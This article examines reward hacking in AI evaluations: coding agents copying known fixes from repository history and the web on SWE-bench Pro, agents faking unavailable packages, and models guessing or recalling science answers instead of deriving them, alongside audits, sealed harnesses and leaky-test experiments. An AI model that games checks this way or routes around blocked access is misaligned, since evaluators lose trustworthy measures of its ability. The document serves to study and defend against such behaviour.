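A stricter check can still reward the wrong thing. The standard scheduling method starts by sorting the activities by finishing time, so Alam and Rastogi also tried rewarding a correctly sorted list. Accuracy on both the number and the schedule fell to nearly zero, because the model gave the sorted list as its schedule.

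## SWE-bench Pro: models that looked up the fix

On software benchmarks, a model can copy a bug fix from the programmers who originally repaired the bug. No test of the fix can expose the copying, because the fix works. The train puzzles are different because a list of train names is a bad answer, which a stricter verifier can catch. In 2026, several teams found models copying fixes on SWE-bench Pro, a widely reported benchmark of programming tasks. In some cases, the copying changed which of two models scored higher.

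### How a repaired bug becomes a task

The SWE-bench family takes its tasks from bugs that programmers have already fixed in public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model gets a description of the problem and the project's code from before the fix, then writes a change to the code, called a patch. Hidden tests then check the patch. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while others already passed and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The original benchmark, from 2023, used 12 Python projects. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699.

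*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor with 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects, and the best model at the time, GPT-5, scored 23.3%. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the builders looked for consecutive saved versions of a project in which the later version fixed a bug or added a feature, and people then wrote up the requirements. For the public tasks, the builders chose projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code, in the hope that AI companies would keep these projects out of their training data.

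A licence does not stop a model from finding the fix during the test. The model is supposed to work as if the bug were still open, but it takes the test as an agent that can run programs, read files and often use the internet. The copy of the project supplied with the task may still contain a record of later changes, including the fix. The project's public website has the current code, and package registries and web archives hold later releases.

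Unlike contamination, this kind of lookup depends on what the model can reach during the test, not on what it saw in training.

### Poolside's weekend gain

Poolside, which develops coding models, discovered the problem in its own training. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that their model Laguna M.1's score on SWE-bench Pro "leapt 20%" over a weekend during one reinforcement learning run, to about 64%. They presumably mean 20 percentage points, from about 44%. The new score would have put the model at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models.

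The team became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump. They found that the model had been searching the project's stored history for the original repair. After they removed the later history, the model looked for the repair on GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects. When they blocked GitHub, it tried web archives, package registries and another code-hosting site, though not always successfully.

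Some cases were harder to judge. In a graphics task from a different benchmark, the agent found a related program on its author's website and took inspiration from it without copying it directly. Programmers often do this, and Adams and colleagues don't think it can simply be dismissed as cheating.

If nobody had noticed that the model was copying fixes, a paper could have claimed that a new training recipe adds 20 points on a hard benchmark and lets a small model beat much larger ones. Most of the usual checks would have supported the claim. A score of 64% on 731 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance could not explain the gain. A random-reward control would probably not have reproduced it, because random rewards would not have favoured attempts that found the fix. The researchers would have concluded, correctly, that the true reward taught the model something. Even much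 better hidden tests would have accepted the copied patches, because they were real repairs.

The comparison with other benchmarks worked only because the team had benchmarks that did not reward the same behaviour. Adams and colleagues found a similar leak in Multi-SWE-bench and, to a lesser extent, in SWE-bench Multilingual, two related benchmarks that cover more programming languages. The gain might well have appeared to replicate on those two.

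Adams and colleagues do not give the model's score after the fixes, so some of the 20 points may have been a capability gain. They also don't explain how the model learned to look up fixes, but training could teach this. If one attempt in a group looks up the fix and the others fail, GRPO strongly reinforces that attempt. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes a similar leak in training tasks, reports that 11 of the 19 full rewards in one training environment went to solutions fetched over the network.

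### Cursor's audit

In June 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, published a much larger check, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting ("Opus 4.8 Max") and judged whether the model had retrieved the known fix. The auditor saw the task and everything the model did, but not whether the patch passed. It concluded that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts. Across all 731 attempts, the model found the fix on the public web in 57% and in the project's stored history in 9%.

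Cursor then reran the models in a sealed harness that removed the project's history until scoring and blocked internet access except to approved package registries.

| Benchmark | Model | Standard harness | Sealed harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
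| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The gap between Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, grew from 12.4 points on the standard SWE-bench Pro scores to 19.0 in the sealed harness. Using the standard scores to compare the two companies' training would have missed about a third of the difference.

On SWE-bench Multilingual, sealing the harness changed the ranking. Composer 2.5 came ninth among the 18 model settings that Jain lists for the standard harness, but last in the sealed one. Sealing also shrank Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 from 14.8 points to 6.0, so about 60% of the apparent progress between the two generations disappeared.

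Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells Composer 2.5, which competes with the other models it tested, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But Composer 2.5 had the largest drop of any model on SWE-bench Pro, a result Cursor would not have wanted to invent.

The 87.1% is also higher than the 69.2% Anthropic reported for Opus 4.8, according to Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8*. Cursor's audit therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's published score was inflated by 14 points. Jain adds that how much models retrieve depends on the prompt, and that they tried it more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

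### Copied fixes and lost points

It is tempting to read the 63% as the share of Opus 4.8's score that was fake. The sealed run shows that this is wrong. The retrieved passes were worth

0.63 × 87.1 ≈ 54.9 points

but sealing cost the model only 14.1 points. The other 32.2 points came from passes without retrieval. If those all survived, the sealed score of 73.0 must include about 40.8 points from tasks whose fix the model had copied before. So it could solve roughly three quarters of those tasks (40.8 out of 54.9) by itself.

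Counting every pass that used a retrieved fix as a failure would have given Opus 4.8 a score of 32%, less than half its score in the sealed harness. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol had the same problem, but METR had no sealed run to narrow the range.

The formula S = C + (1 − C)E also helps to explain why Composer 2.5 lost more points than Opus 4.8. If the sealed score is taken as C, the share of tasks that the model truly solves, then E, its chance of credit on the rest, is

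Opus 4.8 Max: E = (0.871 − 0.730) / (1 − 0.730) ≈ 0.52

Composer 2.5: E = (0.747 − 0.540) / (1 − 0.540) = 0.45

Composer 2.5 got credit on a slightly smaller share of the tasks it could not solve, but it lost more points because there were more of those tasks. A large drop is therefore not a sign that a model is especially prone to copying.

These calculations treat the sealed score as the model's true ability, which is only roughly right. Sealing also blocks legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation or checking how another package works, so some of the 14 points may come from losing that help rather than from losing access to answers. The sealed score could also still be too high, because Cursor left some package registries open, and Poolside had seen its agent look for solutions in such places. Jain also gives no error rate for the auditor.

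*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct check because it compares the same tasks with and without access to GitHub. An unnamed frontier model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them (68%). The model had copied on 48% of the benchmark's tasks, but its score fell by only 15.6 points. This is close to the estimate for Opus 4.8, although the unnamed model could be Opus 4.8.

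### Removing only the later history

Cursor closed several routes at once, so its rerun cannot separate the effect of the stored history from that of the web. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the history in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. They kept the internet off throughout and compared the public version of SWE-bench Pro with a cleaned version that left out only the changes made after each task's starting point in the project's history. The model could still read the earlier history, as a programmer at the time could have.

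| Model | Public version | Later history removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.58% | 53.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.15% | 50.10% |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 43.39% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 51.40% | 49.68% |

Opus 4.6 led its predecessor by 2.9 points on the public version and trailed it by 3.1 on the cleaned one. Sonnet 4.6's lead over Sonnet 4.5 disappeared on the cleaned version. One Qwen model led the other by 6.4 points on the public version and trailed it by 6.3 on the cleaned one. The scores have 95% margins of about 1.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the Opus reversal and very unlikely to explain the Qwen reversal.

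Of the 13 commercial models that Gupta and colleagues compared, nine had scores that changed by less than a point. This made the comparison more misleading, because the leak helped a few models a lot and barely affected their rivals' scores.

Gupta and colleagues also counted how often a model opened the exact original repair and then passed. GPT-5.4 did this on 5.3% of the tasks but lost only 3.3 points in the cleaned version, so it could probably have solved some of those tasks anyway. Opus 4.6 did it on 4.7% and lost 6.9 points. Its loss may be larger than 4.7 points because the count excludes other ways of learning about the repair from the history, such as reading a later change that contains the same code.

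Telling Qwen3.6 27B to consult the project's history before editing also raised its score on the public version from 51.4% to 66.8%, without any training. A developer who had added this instruction as a sensible working habit might have attributed the 15-point gain to better prompting.

The studies disagree about Opus 4.6. Jain found a difference of less than one point on SWE-bench Pro, while Gupta and colleagues measured 6.9 points. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes a third audit, in which the data company Datacurve classed more than 12% of the reviewed attempts by Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 as cheating. Datacurve was launching a rival benchmark at the time. The harness may explain much of the disagreement. Gupta and colleagues encouraged Claude models to use their tools heavily, with targets such as 50 or more calls, and a model that explores more is more likely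 to come across the fix.

Harnesses also affect scores for reasons unrelated to copying. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety describes finding and closing similar leaks in the repository history and on GitHub. With those leaks closed, GPT-5.4-mini still scored 38.3% with a basic command-line harness and 50.7% with OpenAI's Codex. That 12-point difference is almost as large as Opus 4.8's loss in Cursor's test. Comparing one lab's sealed score with another's open score is therefore a poor way to measure retrieval.

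*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) kept the harness fixed and tested eight models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, before and after removing later history. No model scored higher after the removal. Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0. The leak therefore also occurred outside SWE-bench Pro, and it again affected models unequally.

### What OpenAI's audits measured

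OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and SWE-bench Pro in July. The audits mainly found broken tasks, which are a separate problem from the copying, though commentators often mention the audits and the copying together.

OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. That is 16% of the full benchmark, but OpenAI did not check the other 362 tasks in the same way. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details that a correct patch might not have. In one task, they required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

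Faults like these lower scores, but in the same audit OpenAI also found contamination, which raises them. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each task, over as many as 15 turns, to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the task in at least some cases. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have given them away, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for this. The audit shows contamination in all three models, but not how many points it added to any model's score.

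Flawed tests give an advantage to models that copy the original fix. In one task, the hidden tests required a new option called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled that a later release of the software had introduced it. A programmer who fixed the problem independently would probably have failed this task, but a model that recalled or looked up the original fix could pass. Flawed tests also make the sealed results harder to interpret, because some of the 14 points that Opus 4.8 lost may come from tasks on which a correct patch of its own would have failed.

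After the February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which others in the field were also adopting. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. In separate reviews of the flagged tasks, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither review's count includes any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

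Many of the faults again make a task too hard. One task description showed a line of text beginning with a single space, but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Other tasks are too easy because the tests cover too little of the requested feature. The engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI does not estimate how the faults together affect any model's score. Because some faults lower scores and others raise them, subtracting the 30% from a score would not correct it.

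The audit did not measure copying either. Repairing the broken tests would not stop models from copying, because they can also copy the fix for a sound task. If models could no longer look up fixes, the broken tests could still reject their correct patches.

The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June because of copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. After the firm switched to Datacurve's DeepSWE, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The new ranking may be fairer, but we can't tell from the change how much copying had distorted the old one, because DeepSWE's tasks also differ in other ways.

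### A repaired version

Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI tried to fix both problems in SWE-Bench Pro V2. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), leaving 642. Their figure is much higher than OpenAI's 30%, partly because it includes 223 tasks in which they changed only the grading files. To check a rewritten description, they gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the original repair. They kept the new description only if that engineer's patch passed the hidden tests.

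They also removed later history, cut off the internet during the attempt, and graded each patch in a fresh copy of the project. Under these conditions Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems they tested solved 87.2%. So very high scores are possible without looking anything up during the test. The scores also suggest that flaws in the benchmark caused many earlier failures. One task required the name of an application without its file ending, but the description left this out, and no configuration had solved it. Once the description included the requirement, all five systems that Dan and colleagues tried succeeded.

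With the web closed off, a few agents found another shortcut. When they could not download a software package they needed, they made a fake version of it outside their patch. These attempts passed when the tests ran in the agent's own workspace but failed in the fresh copy, so the fresh copy was needed to catch them.

Jain concluded that retrieval is far more common in newer models, but the results for Opus 5 don't fit that trend. When Dan and colleagues left the internet on, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 attempts (5%) and downloaded the task's own project in 25. The auditor had found the older Opus 4.8 retrieving fixes from the web in 57% of its attempts. The two figures come from different harnesses, and clearer task descriptions may have given Opus 5 less reason to search. Anthropic may also have trained the newer model differently.

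None of these precautions stops a model from reproducing a repair it saw in training, even in a sealed harness. The public repairs are older than the models that Dan and colleagues tested, so those models could have seen them. Cursor's sealed scores and the cleaned benchmark that Gupta and colleagues used have the same limitation. On those tests, C may still include some remembered answers.

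## Science questions: right answers by invalid methods

Exam questions test whether a model can work out an answer the examiner already has, so a copied answer isn't useful in the way a copied bug fix is. Most science benchmarks nevertheless check only the final answer. In a 2026 preprint, Ren and colleagues examined how language models answered hard questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They found that many correct answers came from searching, guessing or recalling a result instead of deriving it. They call this solution hacking.

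### What counts as a hacked solution

A solution is hacked if the question was designed to test a derivation and the solution replaces an essential step of that derivation with search, guesswork, recall or an unsupported assertion. For example, one problem asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope. The model got stuck analysing the tension, wrote that it remembered the answer was a parabola, and added a two-line justification. In another, a model listed the first six terms of a sequence (1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9), guessed a formula involving the golden ratio, and checked that it fitted.

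Naboulsi (2026) notes in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that whether a technique is valid or a hack depends on its role in the derivation. Two of the chemistry solutions, for example, identified a metal salt by testing candidates. In the valid one, the model first derived an equation from the data, then tried iron and used the equation to rule out the alternatives. In the hacked one, the model began by recalling thallium sulphate and checked only that it matched the stated 81% metal content, without calculating the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%). The difference between a valid step and a hack can be small, since 81% does single out the sulphate among those three salts.

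A hacked solution can be free of mistakes. For example, a model can find the root of an equation without error by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval containing the root. Ren and colleagues tried a checker that looked only for faulty steps, and it passed 14.7% of the hacked solutions and flagged 53.0% of the honest ones.

### Derivation-adjusted accuracy

Ren and colleagues therefore report a second score, derivation-adjusted accuracy, which credits an answer only if it is correct and validly derived. If A is ordinary accuracy and H is the share of correct answers that a judge flags as hacked, then

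adjusted accuracy = A × (1 − H)

For GPT-5.5, this gives 48.1 × (1 − 0.21) = 38.0%. The table shows the six of eleven models with the highest ordinary accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged as hacked | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
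| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |

GPT-5.5 leads Kimi-K3 by 1.2 points on accuracy but trails it by 3.7 on the adjusted measure. Either gap could be due to chance. The eleven models produced 3,528 solutions, or about 320 each, so the difference between two adjusted scores has a standard error of about 3.9 points if the models' results are independent. The standard error is probably smaller because both models answered the same questions, but the 3.7-point gap is still only about 12 solutions.

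Kimi-K3 also gave no response to 7.2% of the questions. If the published percentages exclude those questions instead of counting them as failures, Kimi-K3's adjusted accuracy over the full set would be 41.7 × 0.928 ≈ 38.7%, almost level with GPT-5.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave no response to 22.7%, so its position is even less certain.

### Can the judge rank models?

Three language models (Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2) judged the solutions by majority vote. To test this panel, Ren and colleagues had experts with PhD-level training label 300 solutions without seeing the judges' verdicts. The panel agreed with the experts about 75% of the time. It caught 63 of the 103 solutions the experts considered hacked (61%) and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 they considered clean. Only one expert labelled each solution, so some of the disagreement may be over solutions that experts would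 also disagree about.

Because the panel's missed hacks outnumbered its false alarms, Ren and colleagues treat their hack rates as lower bounds. Their separate correction of an earlier, single-model judge suggests that it undercounted hacks too. For the three strongest models at the time, the correction raised the estimated share of hacked solutions from 31% to about 37% in mathematics and from about 21% to 38% in chemistry.

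A lower bound for every model does not guarantee the right ranking, because the judge may miss more hacks by one model than by another. The earlier judge tended to accept text that looked like a derivation, while the experts checked whether the model had done the work. In one solution, the model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The judge accepted the claim, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number equals 23² × 1867. Ren and colleagues report that better instructions stopped the judges from accepting text just because it looked like a derivation. In chemistry and physics, most of the remaining errors involve hacks that a judge can detect only by redoing the scientific work. A model whose shortcuts are harder to check could therefore get a higher adjusted score without deriving more answers.

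Nobody has measured this error for Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.5, the two models whose order changed, because all 300 expert-labelled solutions came from GPT-5.2, Opus 4.7 and Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview. Kimi-K3's advantage is largest in mathematics, where the panel flagged 12% of its solutions and 26% of GPT-5.5's. Mathematics is also where the earlier judge agreed with the experts most often (81%, compared with 64% in chemistry), so a real difference in method is plausible. These results don't establish which model derives more correct answers.

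The voting rule could also distort the ranking. No model judges its own work, so only two judges vote on a panel member's solutions, and both must agree to flag one. Gemini's solutions are therefore less likely to be flagged than those of a model judged by all three, which may help explain its rise from fifth place to second. The rule also affects the comparison between Opus 4.7, a panel member with 20.9% of its solutions flagged, and Opus 4.8, with 38.2%. Ren and colleagues checked the Opus comparison with a single outside judge on a shared set of questions, and the flagged share still rose, from 20.4% to 35.2%.

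### Harder questions and searchable answers

The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems, and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts. These figures include wrong answers reached by a shortcut. The results for the two harder sets include weaker models, which hack more, but the rate also rises when only the newest version in each model family is counted (2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%). Hacks missed by the judge are unlikely to explain this trend, because a judge should miss more of them on questions beyond its own ability.

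Difficulty explains only part of the variation in hack rates. PHYBench, a physics benchmark, is among the hardest in the study but has a hack rate of only 16%, compared with 42% for the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that the form of the answer also matters, because a model can try many whole numbers and check each one but can't easily search through all possible formulas.

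Shortcuts also lead to correct answers more often for strong models. GPT-4.1 took a shortcut in 60.4% of its solutions, but only about 7% of those solutions were correct. For GPT-5.5, the figures in the table and its overall hack rate of 22.0% imply that about 46% of hacked solutions were correct, compared with 49% of the others.

### Telling models not to take shortcuts

A model that guesses an answer might also have been able to derive it. Adjusted accuracy counts a guessed answer as a failure, just as METR's usual scoring did with GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs. Ren and colleagues investigated this possibility by giving the three panel models four prompts that discouraged shortcuts and let them say they could not solve a problem rigorously.

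| Prompt | Accuracy | Adjusted accuracy | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 34.7% | 0.0% |
| List of banned shortcuts | 38.3% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Name the method first, then label every key step as derived or guessed | 33.3% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

(Naboulsi gives the rise in abstention as 0% to 27.3%, probably from another version of the results.)

Ren and colleagues argue that if the models could have derived the answers they had guessed, adjusted accuracy should have risen. When the prompt listed banned shortcuts, adjusted accuracy stayed almost the same, and the 3.2-point drop in accuracy came entirely from hacked answers. The evidence from the strictest prompt is less clear. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points, but 3.4 of those came from validly derived answers, so the prompt also discouraged valid reasoning.

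On easier questions, the model sometimes guessed even though it could solve the problem. Adjusted accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 51.9% to 56.2% when the prompt required the model to prove that no other answer was possible.

### Checking the method in training comparisons

Ren and colleagues conjecture that RLVR encourages solution hacking, because a reward for the final answer makes guessing better than giving up. They did not test this. In their study, newer GPT and Gemini models hacked less than older ones, so more recent training does not always make the problem worse.

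Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, ran a more controlled comparison by training the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model twice and changing only the reward. One run rewarded correct final answers, while the other used a second model to score the working against a list of criteria for each problem.

They then gave each trained model up to 1,024 attempts at every AIME 2024 problem. The model rewarded for its working solved about 84% of the problems and the other about 58%, judged by final answers alone. When a problem counted as solved only if at least one correct attempt also had sound working, the figures fell to 62.6% and 26.7%, and the gap grew from 26 points to 36. Checking only final answers therefore understated the difference between the models, though it did not change their ranking.

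With that many attempts, final answers are weak evidence of ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would get the right answer at least once on about 64% of the problems (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴). Requiring sound working rules out most of these lucky guesses. The result still depends on the judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, which had also written the criteria and scored the examples used to train the reward model. A manual check found no sign that the judge favoured the model trained this way.

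The "miracle steps" in the paper's title are sudden jumps to the right answer without deriving it. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer problems of this kind with no working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers in 83% of cases, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed reasoning. They suspect memorisation but call the evidence correlational. The model rewarded for its working produced 71% fewer miracle steps.

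Checking the reasoning can also make RLVR look better. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after RLVR by pass@k, and its results are the best-known evidence that a base model can catch up given enough attempts. This suggests that RLVR adds little new ability. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern when they compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with its RLVR-trained version. But when they also required correct reasoning, the trained version stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 attempts.

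The earlier paper had already tested whether the untrained model was only guessing, by checking the model's reasoning on hard questions it had answered. At least one solution was valid for 24 of 25 questions in one set and 5 of 6 in another. These samples are small, but they suggest that luck explains few of the untrained model's successes in that study. Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model judge whether the reasoning was complete as well as accurate, which may have penalized brief but valid solutions.

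### Is numerical search a shortcut?

The standard prompt in Ren and colleagues' study told models to solve the problem step by step and show their reasoning. It didn't forbid numerical search, which scientists and engineers use every day. Ren and colleagues accept search and enumeration where these are the intended method, but the model has to infer which method is intended. It seems unfair to call a correct solution a hack because it broke an unstated rule.

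Models submit their answers to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as Python functions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says that models may also look up mathematics papers. On one problem, GPT-5.4 Pro apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work, and the problem's author had not known about the preprint. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* discloses this and still describes the problem as solved.

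*SenseMath* (2026) treats using suitable shortcuts in arithmetic as a sign of number sense. It also tests whether models can recognize when a shortcut applies, and GPT-4o-mini classified every problem as suitable for a shortcut, including those designed not to have one. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, by contrast, counts working backwards from the options in a multiple-choice question as exploitation, although many students learn to do this.

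Whether a method counts as a shortcut depends on what the score is supposed to show. In *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, Epoch AI makes a suitably narrow claim about a Google model, that its score shows an improved ability to solve short-answer problems requiring background knowledge and precise computation. Numerical search is compatible with that claim, but it would undermine a claim that the model had become better at deriving results, because the score would include answers for which it derived nothing. Similarly, the National Academies' *Measuring What Counts* (1993) warns that a minimal correct response can fail to show how much mathematics a student knows.

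The method also matters if people want to rely on the model for other problems. *Position*, a paper on AI systems that do science, describes coding agents trying to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. In 4 of 20 runs with the main model and 4 of 8 runs with two other models, the agents reached correct-looking results by faulty reasoning, which failed when conditions changed. This is a good reason to distrust a recalled formula or a lucky guess, but a weaker reason to distrust numerical search, which often still works when the numbers in a problem change. A training method that made a model better at numerical search would produce a real capability gain, even if the model learned nothing about derivation.

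## Weak and strong test suites: a preregistered training comparison

Software tests usually run a program on only a few inputs, so a program that fails on other inputs can still pass. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how such false positives affect training by training one copy of a small coding model with a weak set of tests and another with a much stronger set. The weak tests gave 8.37 points more reward, but the two copies' scores on new tasks differed by only 0.20 points.

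### The experiment

The training tasks came from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises with about 3 tests each. An extension called MBPP+ adds about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise, which catch mistakes that the original tests miss. Suppose an exercise asks for the largest number in a list, and the original tests use only positive numbers. A program that starts with zero as the largest number so far would pass, even though it wrongly returns zero when every number is negative.

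Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 400 steps on 250 exercises, using groups of 8 attempts. Five runs used the original tests for reward and five used the extra tests. Everything else was the same, including the seeds and the amount of computation. Each model then attempted 292 held-out exercises, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, a similar benchmark.

The extra tests determined the held-out score for both versions. If anything, this favours the model that trained on tests of that kind, which makes the small held-out difference more convincing. The stronger reward also left out the original tests, so a program could earn it and still fail one of them, though this happened in only about 1% of rewarded attempts.

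### Rules fixed in advance

Zhang preregistered the main comparison, recording the question, the task split, the number of runs and the method of analysis before seeing any results. Researchers who choose an analysis afterwards can try several and report the one with the most striking result, even without meaning to. The paper labels its preregistered findings as confirmatory and the rest as exploratory.

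A plain significance test would not have suited the question. A small experiment can easily miss a real loss, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that weak tests are harmless. Zhang therefore used a non-inferiority test, which asks whether the data rule out a loss larger than a chosen margin. The loss is

G = held-out score with strong tests − held-out score with weak tests

and the margin was 1.5 points. The weak tests would pass if the upper 95% confidence bound on G was below the margin. The estimate of G was 0.20 points and its upper bound 0.75. Five other ways of calculating the bound gave values between 0.70 and 1.07.

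The margin is wide compared with the small improvement from training. Scores rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, or about 2 points over all 292 exercises. A loss of 1.5 points would have erased most of that gain, and even a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of it. The experiment rules out a large loss in absolute terms, but not a substantial loss relative to the gain. Zhang says the experiment could not reliably detect true gaps between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

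| Finding | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss from weak tests | 0.20 points, upper bound 0.75 | Preregistered |
| Rank correlation between the audit and rewarded false positives | 0.80 | Preregistered |
| False positives among rewarded attempts, flagged tasks and others | 45.9% and 2.1% | Preregistered |
| Growth of false positives over 800 steps, two other models | None detected | Preregistered later |
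| Extra training reward from weak tests | 8.37 points | Exploratory |
| Rewarded false positives that were truly wrong code | 47.6% | Exploratory |
| Recurring errors already present before training | 9 of 11 tasks | Exploratory |

Part of the original plan failed. Before training, Zhang checked 24 false positives by hand, and 8 of the verdicts turned out to depend on flaws in the tests. In a replacement check, which had only about a 1% chance of passing as designed, the evidence overturned 6 of 20 labels. Both failures came before any training results were available and concerned the labelling of wrong code, so they don't undermine the held-out comparison. They led to a review of every rewarded false positive instead of a sample.

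### Where the extra reward came from

With the weak tests, 50.0% of the model's attempts during training passed both sets of tests and another 8.8% passed only the original ones. With the strong tests, 50.4% of attempts earned the reward. The difference in reward is therefore

(50.0 + 8.8) − 50.4 ≈ 8.4 points

and the false positives account for all of it. (The paper also gives 8.8% as a share of rewarded attempts, but the totals only add up if it is a share of all attempts.)

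The two training curves came from different tests, so the same program could earn a reward in one set of runs and none in the other. These unequal settings would have produced a gap even if training had changed nothing, and someone who compared the curves would have concluded that the weak tests taught the model more. Scoring both versions with the same tests on new exercises removed almost all of the gap.

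The 8.37 points also overstate how much wrong code the weak tests rewarded, because the strong tests reject some correct programs. In one exercise, the program must return the length of the longest run of capital letters. The right answer for "Aaa" is 1, but the extra tests required 0 because a faulty reference solution had generated the expected answers. On another exercise, correct programs failed because they were too slow for very large inputs.

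Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded false positives and judged 1,342 (47.6%) to be truly wrong code. The others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, unclear instructions or time limits. Truly wrong programs that earned a reward therefore made up about 4% of attempts, roughly half the headline gap.

The 47.6% figure has a wide 95% interval, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the false positives cluster in a limited number of exercises. The figure also depends on the rules for excusing a failure. Two earlier versions of the rules gave 68.8% and then 59.9%, and each revision could only lower the figure. Two other small models had shares of 45.4% (DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion parameters) and 62.8% (Llama 3.2, 1 billion), although the Llama programs received the least thorough review.

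### Predicting the false positives

Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each exercise in one round of sampling, then ran the original and extra tests on them. Each exercise's leakiness score was the share of programs that failed the extra tests among those that passed the original ones.

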